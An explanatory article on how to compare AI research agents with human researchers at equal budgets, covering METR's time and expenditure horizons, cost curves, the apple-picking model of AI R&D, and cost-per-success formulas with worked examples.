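# Comparing AI agents and human researchers at equal cost

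## What it means to compare agents and researchers at equal cost

An AI agent is a language model running in a program that lets it use tools, write code and launch experiments over many steps. AI laboratories increasingly give agents work that their researchers would otherwise do, such as making a training run faster or reproducing a published result. Whether this saves money depends on what researchers could have done for the same money, so evaluators try to compare the two on an equal budget. But a budget can be set in hours, dollars, tokens or processors, and an agent that beats a researcher on equal hours may lose on equal dollars, or the other way round.

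### Agent runs and human baselines

An agent run begins when someone gives the model a task and a computer environment to work in. Software called a scaffold or harness passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the output until the model submits an answer or hits a limit. Two runs on the same task can end very differently, so evaluators repeat them. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page where the research organisation METR tracks AI capabilities, is based on evaluations with six independent runs per task, each with a cap on tokens and time.

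A human baseline is a person's attempt at the same task. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. It generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. It usually defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. Because the contractors have no prior familiarity with the task, METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long an expert needs. But excluding failed attempts tends to understate the cost, since an employer pays for those hours too.

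Many evaluators publish less detail than this. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, cites a review that found comparisons with human baselines are routinely under-specified. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to state how long participants had, how long they took, what resources they could use and how much they were paid. Readers need these facts to work out what the human result cost.

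METR uses its baselines to compute a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. To find it, METR fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures against task length and sees where the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works, which is typically several times less. In a later note on measuring agents in dollars, METR (2026) acknowledges that the time horizon does not fully specify either side's budget for tokens, experiments or calendar time. This omission matters much more if agents keep making progress as their costs approach a person's than if they stall long before then.

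### Hours

Equal clock time means that both sides start and stop together. This makes sense when a deadline matters, but it is a poor way to judge value because the cost of an hour of agent work varies. METR ran agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the least time, and let each agent use 32 processors at once. The two human contestants METR interviewed had mostly used one. METR also noticed, informally, that agents able to run experiments in parallel spent their inference money about twice as fast.

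Comparing by clock time favours whichever side can use more resources per hour, usually the agent. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) gave agents and human workers the same office and engineering tasks. Where both succeeded, the agents took 88.3% less time. The humans charged an average of $24.79 per task, while an open-source agent cost $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4 and $0.94 with GPT-4o, both old models by now. Very roughly, an agent could have made eight or nine attempts in the time a human took to make one, or ten to twenty-six for the same money, depending on the model. The agents' success rates were also 32.5 to 49.5% lower than the humans', so they needed the extra attempts.

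Comparing by hours can also understate agents' performance. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a post from METR staff, joelbkr gives the example of WeirdML, a set of machine-learning puzzles on which agents spend at most a few dollars per run. The benchmark's author thinks each puzzle would take a person a few hours, which would cost hundreds of dollars in labour. The post argues that all-in cost is the better comparison for economic decisions and would make agents look stronger.

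Human working hours, unlike clock time, measure only the attention people give to a problem. An agent running unattended overnight uses almost none, so a comparison at equal working hours greatly favors agents. It is still a sensible comparison for a laboratory that has spare money and processors but cannot hire. Agents always need a little human time, because someone has to write the task and read the result. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, people who handed whole tasks to AI tools worked 17.7% more slowly than people who used none, partly because of the time they spent checking and debugging. People who delegated single steps worked 24.3% faster.

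### Tokens, processors and energy

A token is a word or piece of a word. Language models read and write in tokens, and providers bill by the token. Giving agents the same token budget equalizes the amount of text that passes through their models. A token budget is enough to rank agents against each other, but human work has no equivalent unit, so ranking agents against a researcher requires converting tokens into money.

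Token counts are an unreliable measure of cost even between agents. Providers split text into tokens differently, so *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) warns against comparing raw counts for Claude and GPT models. Tokens also differ in price. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) recorded 2,700 coding runs with the Kimi K3 model and found that the model's output made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost. Most of the other tokens were old context that the model reread at a steep discount. Cutting tokens can even raise the cost. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool outputs raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to recover the missing information.

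The level of the cap also affects the comparison. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models at the UK AI Security Institute with budgets far above the usual ones. Scores on several benchmarks kept rising well past the usual limits, and newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets. A tight cap therefore favours older models and understates what a laboratory could get by paying more. Published limits were expressed in tokens, maximum turns or clock time, so McFadyen and colleagues had to estimate equivalents from their own runs.

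One way to compare agents and researchers is to give them equal computing, measured in processor-hours or in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on a chip). Evaluators usually count only experiment compute, the processor time used by the training runs and tests that a researcher or agent launches. A person can then think for a week between experiments without that time being counted. Experiments made up around 70 to 90% of the cost of most of METR's agent runs, whereas the two contestants had each spent about $3,000 to $4,000 on processors across all their records, and one of them told METR that he had been short of ideas rather than compute. Equal processor-hours therefore cover most of the agent's cost but very little of the human's, which favours the human. Counting the processors that run the model itself favours the human further. FLOP also leave out idle chips, which still cost rent.

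Some researchers prefer to measure energy. *Position* (2026) argues for reporting joules per token because power and cooling constrain large data centres, and notes that list prices for tokens vary more than tenfold between providers. But the energy used per token also varies, and *Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts it at 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours per output token. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) notes that a low figure per token can mislead, because a longer answer spreads the fixed energy of a request over more tokens while using more energy in total. For humans, it is hard to know what to count. A brain draws about 20 watts, the usual textbook figure, so it uses 160 watt-hours in an eight-hour day, equivalent to some 320,000 output tokens at a mid-range estimate. This comparison makes people look very energy-efficient, but it leaves out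 the energy used for their offices, their food and every experiment they run.

### Dollars, and what goes on the bill

Dollars are the only one of these units that can cover wages, tokens and processors together. METR prefers them because laboratories trade off dollars when choosing between human and agent labour. It also uses them to define its expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. An equal-dollar comparison favours whichever side is cheap at current prices, so it goes out of date when those prices change. It is also only as accurate as the cost figures it uses.

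METR assumes a researcher's wage is $150 an hour, equivalent to a salary of $300,000 a year. Payroll taxes, benefits, office space and management add to this cost. Researchers also need time to learn the task. One NanoGPT contestant spent about 70 hours on his first record, mostly learning the code and the submission process. His latest took about ten minutes, though he called that unrepresentative. Failed ideas took up most of the contestants' time. The same contestant estimated that he spent another 500 hours over the year on thinking and discussion that he could not assign to any one record. At $150 an hour, that time would cost $75,000, which METR's estimate of human spending per improvement excludes.

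An agent's cost includes inference (the cost of running the model, usually tokens multiplied by the price per token) and the compute used in experiments. It must also include failed runs, which are often the expensive ones. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that models generally use more tokens on coding problems that they all fail than on problems that they all solve. The difference was about two million tokens for Kimi-K2 and under half a million for GPT-5. Engineers also have to build the harness, and a bad one is expensive to run. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* cites a comparison in which the cost of a finished software feature varied about 2.5-fold between harnesses running the same model. Someone also has to check the results, and the cost of checking grows with the number of attempts. Because training times are noisy, METR did at least 40 reruns of every NanoGPT solution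 that was claimed to make progress.

Learning time and harness-building are both set-up costs, and a fair comparison treats them alike. If the evaluator counts 70 hours of learning as part of the researcher's cost, the agent's cost should include the engineers who wrote its tools. If the work will continue for a year, both costs become small per task, and the evaluator can reasonably leave them out. Evaluators usually exclude the developer's spending on training the model, much as they exclude the cost of the researcher's university education.

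### Three prices for the same token

Most published comparisons use the provider's list price per token. This is the right price for an outside customer, provided the evaluator multiplies it by measured use. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, compared the bills of eight models on nine tasks and found that the model with the lower list price cost more in 21.8% of pairings. Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 78% lower than GPT-5.2's, but it cost 22% more to use because it produced far more "thinking" text before answering. The number of thinking tokens varied by up to a factor of 9.7 across repeated runs of a single query, so one run is a weak basis for any cost figure.

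A laboratory running its own model pays for chips, power and operating staff rather than the list price, which also includes a margin and reflects competition. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the premium for reasoning models fell from 83 times to 0.51 times within two quarters, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap rival. Production costs can hardly have fallen that much in that time. Outsiders probably cannot work out the laboratory's own cost. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) describes the token as a currency "whose production cost cannot be computed".

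A laboratory deciding whether to run research agents should price the processors at the value of what it gives up by using them. If the processors would otherwise sit idle, that is little more than the price of the electricity. If customers are waiting to use the same model, the laboratory could have sold every token its agents use, so the list price is a decent estimate. If the agents delay a training run, the laboratory could be giving up even more, depending on how much the processors are worth to it.

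### A worked example

The following figures are invented. A researcher takes 8 hours to do a task, costs $150 an hour, and uses $128 of processor time. One agent attempt takes 1 hour and uses $60 of tokens and $16 of processor time. The last column gives the number of complete agent attempts, run one after another, that the cost of one human effort would buy.

| Held equal | One human effort | One agent attempt | Attempts |
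|---|---|---|---|
| Clock time | 8 hours | 1 hour | 8 |
| Full bill | $1,328 | $76 | 17 |
| Wages and tokens only | $1,200 | $60 | 20 |

Leaving out experiment compute favours the agent because its advantage is smallest there: the researcher uses 8 times as much processor time as one attempt, but the wages are 20 times the token bill. Evaluators do leave it out, and METR notes that RE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark of AI research tasks, did so when plotting people and agents against expenditure. The omission would matter far more for an agent that spent as heavily on experiments as METR's did. If each attempt used $240 of processor time, 80% of its bill, the researcher's $1,328 would buy only 4 attempts. With the original figures, it buys 17. That would rise to 36 for a laboratory whose own tokens cost a third of the list price, and fall to 8 if a researcher spent half an hour checking each attempt.

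Those attempts are useful only if someone can pick the good one. Running k attempts and keeping the one that scores highest is called best-of-k. METR, in a review of capability metrics, treats it as one more way of operating an agent and counts the cost of all k attempts. The choice of unit in the example therefore determines k. The researcher is compared with the best of 8 attempts on equal hours, and with the best of 17 on equal expenditure.

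## Theory: cost curves, where they cross, and why

An agent that beats a researcher when each has $1,000 may lose when each has $10,000, so an equal-cost comparison depends on the size of the budget as well as the unit. Evaluators can show results across a range of budgets with a cost curve, which plots the score on a task against spending. METR's review of capability metrics uses s_A(x) for the score an agent reaches by spending x, and s_H(x) for the score a human reaches. The inverse of the human curve, s_H⁻¹(s), is the amount a person would need to spend to reach the score s.

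Suppose an agent and a human each try to make a program faster. The agent speeds it up by 0.6% for $100, 1.2% for $1,000 and 1.4% for $10,000. The human speeds it up by 1% for every $2,500. Between the agent's three points, we assume its speedup rises linearly with the logarithm of spending.

| Budget | Agent's gain | Human's gain | Cost of a human matching the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.6% | 0.04% | $1,500 |
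| $1,000 | 1.2% | 0.4% | $3,000 |
| $10,000 | 1.4% | 4% | $3,500 |

The agent wins threefold at $1,000 and loses almost as badly at $10,000.

Real curves are harder to draw. An evaluator can record the score at intervals during one long run, or start separate runs with different budgets. METR warns that the two methods are comparable only if the agent's behavior doesn't depend on what it expects to happen later. A researcher with a week may spend the first day reading, while one with a single day would start coding at once. The week-long attempt's score after one day would then underestimate what a researcher could do with a one-day budget. METR therefore recommends telling both agents and humans their budget and how they will be scored, though it doesn't know how much difference this makes.

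### Measures of the agent alone

Most evaluations report the score at one fixed budget, which in the example is 1.2% at $1,000. This is enough if agents stop improving at a small budget. If they keep improving, a different budget could reverse the ranking of two agents, and a reader who sees only one point on each curve can't tell whether it would.

Other evaluators raise the budget until the curve flattens and report the score at the plateau. The example agent plateaus at about 1.4%, if the evaluator counts a gain of 0.2 points for ten times the money as flat. This measure is undefined for an agent that never plateaus. It also leaves out the cost of reaching the plateau, and this agent got most of the way there for a tenth of the money.

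Expenditure at a fixed score, s_A⁻¹(s), is the amount an agent must spend to reach score s. The example agent needs about $460 to gain 1%. Researchers often use this measure to track how fast AI is getting cheaper, but it is undefined for a gain of 2%, which the agent has not reached at any budget. METR suspects that new models make the most difference at high expenditure, where they reach scores that earlier models could hardly have reached at any price. Comparing expenditure at a score low enough for the earlier models to reach would miss that improvement.

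### Measures against a human

Four more measures use the human curve as well. The table gives METR's formulas, with the values from the example.

| Measure | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-equivalent expenditure | s_H⁻¹(s_A(x)) | $3,000 at a budget of $1,000 |
| Expenditure horizon | the largest x at which s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x) | about $3,260 |
| Expenditure saving | the largest value of s_H⁻¹(s_A(x)) − x | $2,000 at a budget of $1,000; about $2,070 at most |
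| Human-relative cost | s_H⁻¹(s) ÷ s_A⁻¹(s) | 3, for a gain of 1.2% |

Human-equivalent expenditure is what a person would have to spend to match the agent's score. At $150 an hour, the $3,000 in the example is 20 hours of work. METR's time horizon is similar but reduces each result to a pass or a fail, which discards information. Human-equivalent expenditure uses the continuous score, but this requires measuring the whole human curve instead of one point on it. It is also unreliable where the human curve is flat, because a tiny difference in score corresponds to a huge difference in cost, and it is undefined if the agent scores higher than any human has.

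METR introduced the expenditure horizon in July 2026, in its post on measuring agents in dollars. In the example, the curves cross at about $3,260, where the agent and the human have each gained 1.3%. Above that budget, the human is the better buy. The horizon is unstable when the two curves have similar slopes, because a small error in either one moves the crossing a long way. If the agent is ahead at every budget, there is no crossing. If the curves cross several times, the formula gives only the last crossing, even if the human was also ahead over some range of smaller budgets.

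The horizon also depends heavily on the estimate of human cost. If a human in the example needed only $1,000 for each 1%, the horizon would be about $1,220. At $10,000 for each 1%, it would be roughly $14,300, assuming the agent's curve continues along the same line. But the gain at the crossing would rise only from 1.2% to 1.4%, because the agent's curve is so flat there. METR defends its method by arguing that a poor estimate of wages distorts the dollar figure much more than the size of the improvement that agents can deliver before humans overtake them.

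A buyer who spends up to the expenditure horizon on the agent saves nothing, since a human would have achieved as much for the same money. The expenditure saving is largest if the buyer stops earlier, where the next dollar buys as much improvement from the agent as from the human, which is near $650 in the example. METR thinks the saving reflects an agent's economic value somewhat better than the horizon does, but finds the horizon easier to explain and estimate. The two figures are close when the agent makes nearly all its progress at once. If it had gained 1.3% for $10 and nothing afterwards, the horizon would be $3,250 and the saving $3,240.

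The saving is real only if the buyer would otherwise have paid a human. Suppose a 1% speedup is worth $1,500 to the buyer, who therefore wouldn't pay a human $2,500 for it. The buyer does best by spending about $390 on the agent, which leaves them about $1,040 better off, half the measured saving. METR's review includes an expenditure-adjusted score for this situation, but the evaluator has to put a value on the improvement to use it.

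Human-relative cost is the human's cost divided by the agent's cost at the same score so, despite the name, a higher number means a cheaper agent. In the example, the ratio is 15 for a gain of 0.6%, 3 for a gain of 1.2% and 0.35 for a gain of 1.4%, so a claim that an agent is "three times cheaper" means little without the score. The ratio is the same at every score only if one curve is a horizontally stretched copy of the other. It can be calculated at any score that both sides have reached, even if the curves never cross.

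That last property now matters in practice. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and human experts the same new AI research problems. Both planned experiments for a separate coding agent to carry out, with a limit of 40 hours on one H100 processor. On the four tasks for which *TasteVal* plots scores against dollars, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 consistently outscored the humans at lower cost. The paper therefore calls the model's expenditure horizon "not well-defined" within the budgets observed. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average and an expert's run cost $9,123.

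Jaffe and Sherburn's main measure is a ratio like human-relative cost, but it uses processor time. They take the final score of whichever run did worse, then divide the compute the expert needed to reach it by the compute the model needed. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each task, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The gap in dollars is about 32-fold, mostly because of wages, as the experts worked a median of 67 hours at an average of $119 an hour. Once a model passes the expert's best score, the ratio measures only how quickly it reached that score. Jaffe and Sherburn get around this by comparing the newest models with an earlier one, Opus 5.0, and converting the result back into human units.

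### The apple-picking model

These measures don't explain why the curves should cross, but *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) offers a simple explanation. It treats the possible improvements to an algorithm as apples on a tree. A robot picks faster than a person but can reach only the low branches, while the person can reach all of them.

A "low" apple is an improvement that agents can find. Cunningham and Shetty take examples from the NanoGPT speedrun. AI systems contributed a patch that cut training time by about 1.2% by replacing slow Python loops with library calls, and another that cut it by about 0.9% by merging two processor operations. A human contributor developed Muon, a new method of updating the model's weights, which cut training time by 21%.

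Let λ be the share of improvements within the agent's reach. Let r_A and r_H be the rates at which agents and humans find improvements per unit of expenditure, and let x_A and x_H be the amounts spent on each. The share of improvements that nobody has found yet is:

remaining = λ · exp(−r_A·x_A − r_H·x_H) + (1 − λ) · exp(−r_H·x_H)

The λ term covers the low apples, which both agents and humans can pick, and the other term covers the high apples, which only humans can pick. The exponentials come from assuming that both search at random, so each dollar spent yields a fixed fraction of the apples still within reach. An agent working alone soon approaches a floor of 1 − λ because it can't pick the high apples, while a human working alone eventually finds them all.

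Suppose that 30% of improvements are within the agent's reach and that it searches ten times as fast as the human for the same money, with r_A = 10 and r_H = 1 per $10,000. The two curves cross near $3,430, where each has found 29% of the improvements.

### When to switch to humans

A rational buyer would stop paying for agents long before that crossing. The next dollar spent on the agent finds improvements at a rate of r_A times the low apples that remain:

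λ · r_A · exp(−r_A·x_A − r_H·x_H)

The next dollar spent on a human finds improvements at a rate of r_H times all the apples that remain:

r_H · [λ · exp(−r_A·x_A − r_H·x_H) + (1 − λ) · exp(−r_H·x_H)]

The buyer should switch when these are equal. Both contain the factor exp(−r_H·x_H), so it cancels, and the switching point does not depend on how much the buyer has spent on humans. What is left is:

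λ · (r_A − r_H) · exp(−r_A·x_A) = (1 − λ) · r_H

Solving for x_A gives the threshold:

x_A = (1 / r_A) · ln[λ · (r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ) · r_H)]

In the example, the fraction inside the logarithm is 0.3 × 9 / 0.7, or about 3.86, and its logarithm is 1.35. Dividing by 10 and multiplying by the $10,000 unit gives about $1,350. The buyer should spend the first $1,350 on agents and everything after that on humans.

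Someone with $3,430 finds 29% of the improvements by spending it all on agents or all on humans. They find about 37% by spending $1,350 on agents and $2,080 on humans.

The expenditure saving is also largest at $1,350, because it stops growing when the next dollar is worth the same whether it is spent on the agent or on a human. By then the agent has found 22% of the improvements. A human would have needed about $2,510 to find as many, so the agent has saved about $1,160, roughly a third of the expenditure horizon.

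The threshold is positive only if λ · r_A is greater than r_H. In the example, λ · r_A is 0.3 × 10 = 3 and r_H is 1, so agents are worth paying for. If agents could reach less than a tenth of the improvements, they would never be worth using, even though they search ten times as fast, because most of the money would be spent searching for improvements they can't reach.

### Why a second run does not double the gain

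In the apple-picking model, running an agent twice does not double the benefit, even if the agent beats a human at $1,000, because the first run has already taken most of the low apples. An agent and a human who each spend $3,430 tie at 29%. A further $3,430 on each side takes the agents to 30% and the humans to 50%. Starting the second run from the original algorithm and merging the results would not help, since agents can reach at most 30% from there.

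For the same reason, the expenditure horizon depends on what work has already been done. Earlier human work doesn't change it, because random searching removes low and high apples in the same proportion, leaving fewer improvements for both the agent and the human it competes with. Earlier work by agents removes only low apples. After agents have spent $500, the horizon for another agent of the same ability falls from $3,430 to about $1,950, and after $1,350 it falls to zero.

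This creates a dilemma for evaluators who want to test agents on real algorithms. METR recommends starting from an older version of the algorithm, one that does not already contain much work by agents. But if the version is too old, the model's training data may include the later improvements, and the model would then be reproducing them instead of finding them itself.

The model predicts that each new agent produces a one-off jump in progress. Human effort removes a constant fraction of what remains over time, which appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A new agent moves the line down without changing its slope. Cunningham and Shetty contrast this with most growth models of AI research, in which AI either makes researchers faster or replaces them with digital equivalents, so better AI permanently speeds up progress. Those models describe an algorithm with one number, such as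 its efficiency. The apple-picking model uses two, the low apples remaining and the high apples remaining, so an agent can have much more left to improve in one algorithm than in another that is equally efficient. Real progress would probably look smoother because developers release models and improve harnesses so often.

Cunningham and Shetty also tried to express the ability of agents in March 2026 as an amount of human labour, but their post gives two figures. They first write that agents can find improvements to frontier algorithms worth about a week of professional work, then later put it at around a month, based on a "very loose reading of the evidence". At $150 an hour, a week costs $6,000 and a month about $25,000, so the difference is too big to ignore in a cost comparison. Their only direct support for the week is one researcher's estimate for one task, which ranged from a few days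 to a bit over a week. Neither figure covers the models released since.

### Is there really a ceiling?

The model depends on the claim that agents run out of improvements they can find. *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark of real AI research problems, found that, as the model predicts, most gains came early and performance typically stopped improving after about nine hours. Agents then spent their compute on retries, debugging and repeats of similar experiments. But *ResearchGym* attributes this to agents losing track of their work as the record of it grows, which is a different problem from running out of improvements to find. An engineer could fix the tracking problem without improving the underlying AI model.

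*Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) suggests that a better harness helps. It compared three harnesses running the same model, GLM-5, on a set of machine-learning tasks. AIDE and Codex improved quickly, then mostly plateaued. AiScientist started more slowly, probably because it spent its early budget on planning, but kept improving after the other two had stalled. So λ depends on the harness as well as the model, and a laboratory that sees a plateau should consider changing the harness before going back to paying humans.

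Agents also give up before their budget runs out. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents had days to work on open research questions, but both runs used less than half the budget for model calls. One agent rejected all six of its approaches within fourteen hours and never changed direction again, although it had 110 hours left. Its curve would plateau, but that would be little evidence of what the agent could have found if something had made it continue. METR's harness for NanoGPT did push agents to continue, and their gains still roughly levelled off once spending reached the low thousands of dollars. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), regard that result as consistent with apple-picking.

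A larger allowance is a weak test for the same reason. *RSIGym* (2026), in which agents try to improve a smaller language model, doubled the allowance of two agents from $500 to $1,000 per run and got mixed results. In its main experiment, agents spent between 6.5% and 83.3% of their allowance, and raising a limit that agents don't reach does not show how more spending would affect the results.

The best evidence against a hard ceiling comes from *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), which tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Every system kept producing better solutions as its budget grew. The paper measured this with Elo ratings, which convert win rates into points so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Repeated independent attempts gain exactly 400 points for each tenfold increase in budget, because the best of ten times as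 many attempts is ten times as likely to win. The agents' rate of improvement instead peaked and then declined as budgets grew.

This is less of a problem for the apple-picking model than it seems, because Elo depends on which solution is better, not on how much better it is. An agent approaching a ceiling can keep raising its Elo by finding slightly better solutions, even as the improvements become worth almost nothing. To decide whether to keep spending, a buyer would need to know the gains in percentage points or dollars. McFadyen and colleagues measured scores directly and sorted their curves by where they flattened, with a separate category for curves that had not flattened within the tested budget. Tasks in that category have either no ceiling or one too high to matter at those budgets.

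Any ceiling rises with each generation of models. METR's review quotes McFadyen and colleagues as finding that newer models improved mainly by completing more tasks more reliably, rather than by using fewer tokens. In apple-picking terms, λ rose more than r_A. Cunningham and Shetty sketch a version of their model in which agents work on AI itself, so the apples they pick make the next robot taller. Progress then sustains itself without humans only if there are enough apples just above the current robot's reach. They present this version as a proof of concept and do not estimate how many such apples there are.

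### People pick the low apples first

The model's least realistic assumption is that search is random. Researchers choose where to look, and they usually try the easy things first. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that people can direct their attention, but say it isn't clear whether this would change their conclusions much.

If humans find the easiest improvements first, at least one of the model's predictions changes. Suppose that humans have already found 20% of the improvements in the example. If they searched at random, 24 of the remaining 80 are within the agent's reach, and its expenditure horizon is still $3,430. If they found only improvements within the agent's reach, 10 such improvements remain, and the horizon drops to about $520. Earlier human work then shortens the horizon, contrary to the model, so agents should look best on new problems and worst on algorithms that experts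 have spent years refining.

The results from *TasteVal* are consistent with this. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote their tasks from scratch, so nobody had already found the easy improvements. They had an AI model classify 540 of the solutions that models submitted, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the human experts' solutions did either: 72% combined published techniques, 20% tuned a standard recipe and 8% modified an existing component. The experts were therefore mostly looking for the same easy improvements as the agents. Within 40 hours of processor time they had little reason to attempt harder ones, so their greater ability to find those, if they had it, would not have shown. The results therefore don't establish that Opus 5.5 would also win on a mature algorithm at every budget.

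Agents may direct their search too. Cunningham and Shetty suggest that agents are good at reaching the nearest local optimum and worse at finding distant ones. If so, whether an agent finds an improvement would depend on how far that improvement is from the current algorithm, and a human who switched to a very different algorithm would bring new improvements within the agent's reach.

### Experiments that both sides must pay for

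The model assumes that progress comes from thinking alone, but most ideas in AI research need an experiment, and agents and humans pay the same price for processors. Suppose a human spends $100 of labour on each idea, an agent spends $10 of tokens, and both are equally likely to find something within reach. The agent then searches ten times as fast per dollar. If every idea also needs a $100 experiment, the costs rise to $200 and $110, and the agent's advantage falls to 1.8 times. With 30% of improvements within reach, λ · r_A falls to about half of r_H, so the buyer should not use the agent, even though its ability and token price haven't changed.

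An agent could regain the advantage by choosing its experiments more carefully, or lose more of it by running too many, as METR believes its own agents did on NanoGPT. But r_A also depends on the problem. Agents should save the most money where tests are cheap and the least where a single test takes a large training run. Cunningham and Shetty likewise expect agents to do better at improving prompts and harnesses than at pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, where testing whether a change works at scale can be costly.

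Other bottlenecks lie outside the task. Cunningham and colleagues consider a process whose total compute is the sum of what two steps use, where AI can improve only one step. If each step uses half the compute, an agent that eliminated all the compute in its own step would only double the efficiency of the process. A human researcher could move to the other step once improving the first no longer helped much. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that some improvements have natural limits. For example, processor code running at 50% efficiency can at most double in speed. Such a limit flattens the human curve too, so the straight human line in the earlier example would overstate what a large human budget could buy.

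### Working together

The comparisons so far have the agent and the human working separately or one after the other. METR also describes a hybrid curve, for a human who uses an agent as an assistant. If people choose well when to use agents, the hybrid curve should lie above the other two, because a person can always decline the help. But people do not always choose well, and METR cites Becker and colleagues (2025), who found that AI tools made software developers less productive.

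Collaboration would alter the switching rule too. In the apple-picking model, the buyer uses agents once and then pays humans until a better agent comes out. But Cunningham and Shetty note that the model leaves out how human discoveries enable agents to make more. A new training method, for example, comes with untuned settings, which an agent can tune cheaply. A laboratory would then alternate between the two, paying an agent to exploit each human discovery until the agent's returns fell below those of another hour of a researcher's time. The agent's total value would depend on how often researchers discover something new, and a single run from one starting point would understate it.

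## Theory: what repeated cheap attempts can buy

An agent that fails nine times out of ten can still cost less per success than a researcher who always succeeds. Many research tasks are pass or fail, such as proving a theorem or fixing a bug. On these tasks, spending more on an agent mostly buys more attempts. The buyer needs to know how many attempts a success takes and how much it costs to check whether an attempt succeeded.

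### The price of one success

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, divide the cost of one attempt, C, by the probability that it succeeds, p:

cost-of-pass = C / p

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. An agent that costs $20 an attempt and succeeds 10% of the time therefore has an expected cost per solution, or cost-of-pass, of $200. Erol and colleagues assume that a qualified expert is almost always right, so the expert's cost-of-pass is the fee. At $150 an hour, an expert who needs eight hours costs $1,200, six times as much as the agent.

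This assumes that checking is free. If checking each attempt takes $100 of an expert's time, an attempt costs $120 and a solution costs $1,200 on average, the same as the expert's own work. Even with free tokens, a solution would cost $1,000. A budget of $1,200 pays for ten checked attempts, and there is a 35% chance that all ten fail.

Averaging over many problems can make an agent look far cheaper than it is. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, got 14.6% of its attempts right on AIME 2024, a school mathematics contest, at about $0.0006 an attempt. Dividing the cost per attempt by the success rate gives less than half a cent per solution. But Erol and colleagues calculate the cost separately for each problem, and use an expert's cost of $20 for any problem the model never solves. Their average is $14.67 per problem, which implies that the model failed all eight of its attempts on about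 22 of the 30 problems.

The expert's wage therefore determines how much a failure costs. Small, error-prone models became slightly more attractive when Erol and colleagues repeated the calculation with Indian wages, because falling back on an expert cost less.

### Paying a person when the agent fails

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, build this fallback into the calculation. *GDPval* is OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations. In their scenario, a professional reviews the agent's work and does the whole task again if it isn't good enough. Let M be the cost of the agent's attempt, R the cost of the review, H the cost of the professional doing the task, and p the probability that the agent's work passes:

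expected cost = M + R + (1 − p) · H

This is less than H only if p is greater than (M + R) / H. On average, the professionals' work cost $361 and a review cost $86. The paper's cost ratios imply that an attempt by GPT-5 cost about 76 cents, so it had to succeed 24% of the time to break even. It succeeded 39% of the time, which lowered the expected cost by 15%, to $307. GPT-4o cost about 7 cents an attempt but succeeded only 12.5% of the time, so trying it first raised the expected cost to $402.

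Patwardhan and colleagues also let the professional try the agent n times before taking over:

expected cost = (M + R) · [1 − (1 − p)^n] / p + (1 − p)^n · H

Each extra attempt costs M + R and has a probability p of saving H, so the break-even success rate is the same for any n. According to this formula, if the agent is worth trying once, it is worth retrying until it succeeds, which costs (M + R) / p on average. This is the cost-of-pass with checking included, about $222 for GPT-5.

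The advice to keep trying depends on p staying the same after a failure. Patwardhan and colleagues expect p to rise, because the professional can correct the prompt, and they expect reviews to get faster too. But a task that the agent has already failed once is probably harder than average, which lowers p.

For the research task above, an attempt costs $20, a review $100 and the expert $1,200, so the break-even success rate is 10%. At a 30% success rate, making one attempt and hiring the expert if it fails costs $960 on average, while repeating attempts until one succeeds costs $400. At 5%, making a single attempt before turning to the expert raises the expected cost from $1,200 to $1,260.

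The *GDPval* figures probably understate how much of the agents' work was usable, because work counts as a success only if a grader preferred it to a professional's. When other experts reviewed the losing work, they most often rated GPT-5's "acceptable but subpar". But the formula leaves out the damage from mistakes that the reviewer misses. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing work as catastrophic. If reviewers missed a tenth of those cases, damage of about $30,000 per missed case would cancel out the average saving of $54 a task.

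Agents probably need a higher success rate in research than in office work, because checking research takes a larger share of the effort. In *GDPval*, reviewing a task took 109 minutes and doing it took 404. Checking an experiment can mean running it again, and if that costs half as much as the original work, the agent has to succeed more than half the time.

### How long a task can be

Agents succeed less often on longer tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of the task, measured by how long a human would take. Its success rate then halves with every h hours of task length:

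p = 2^(−t/h)

The half-life h is the same as the 50% time horizon, so an agent with a two-hour half-life completes a quarter of four-hour tasks.

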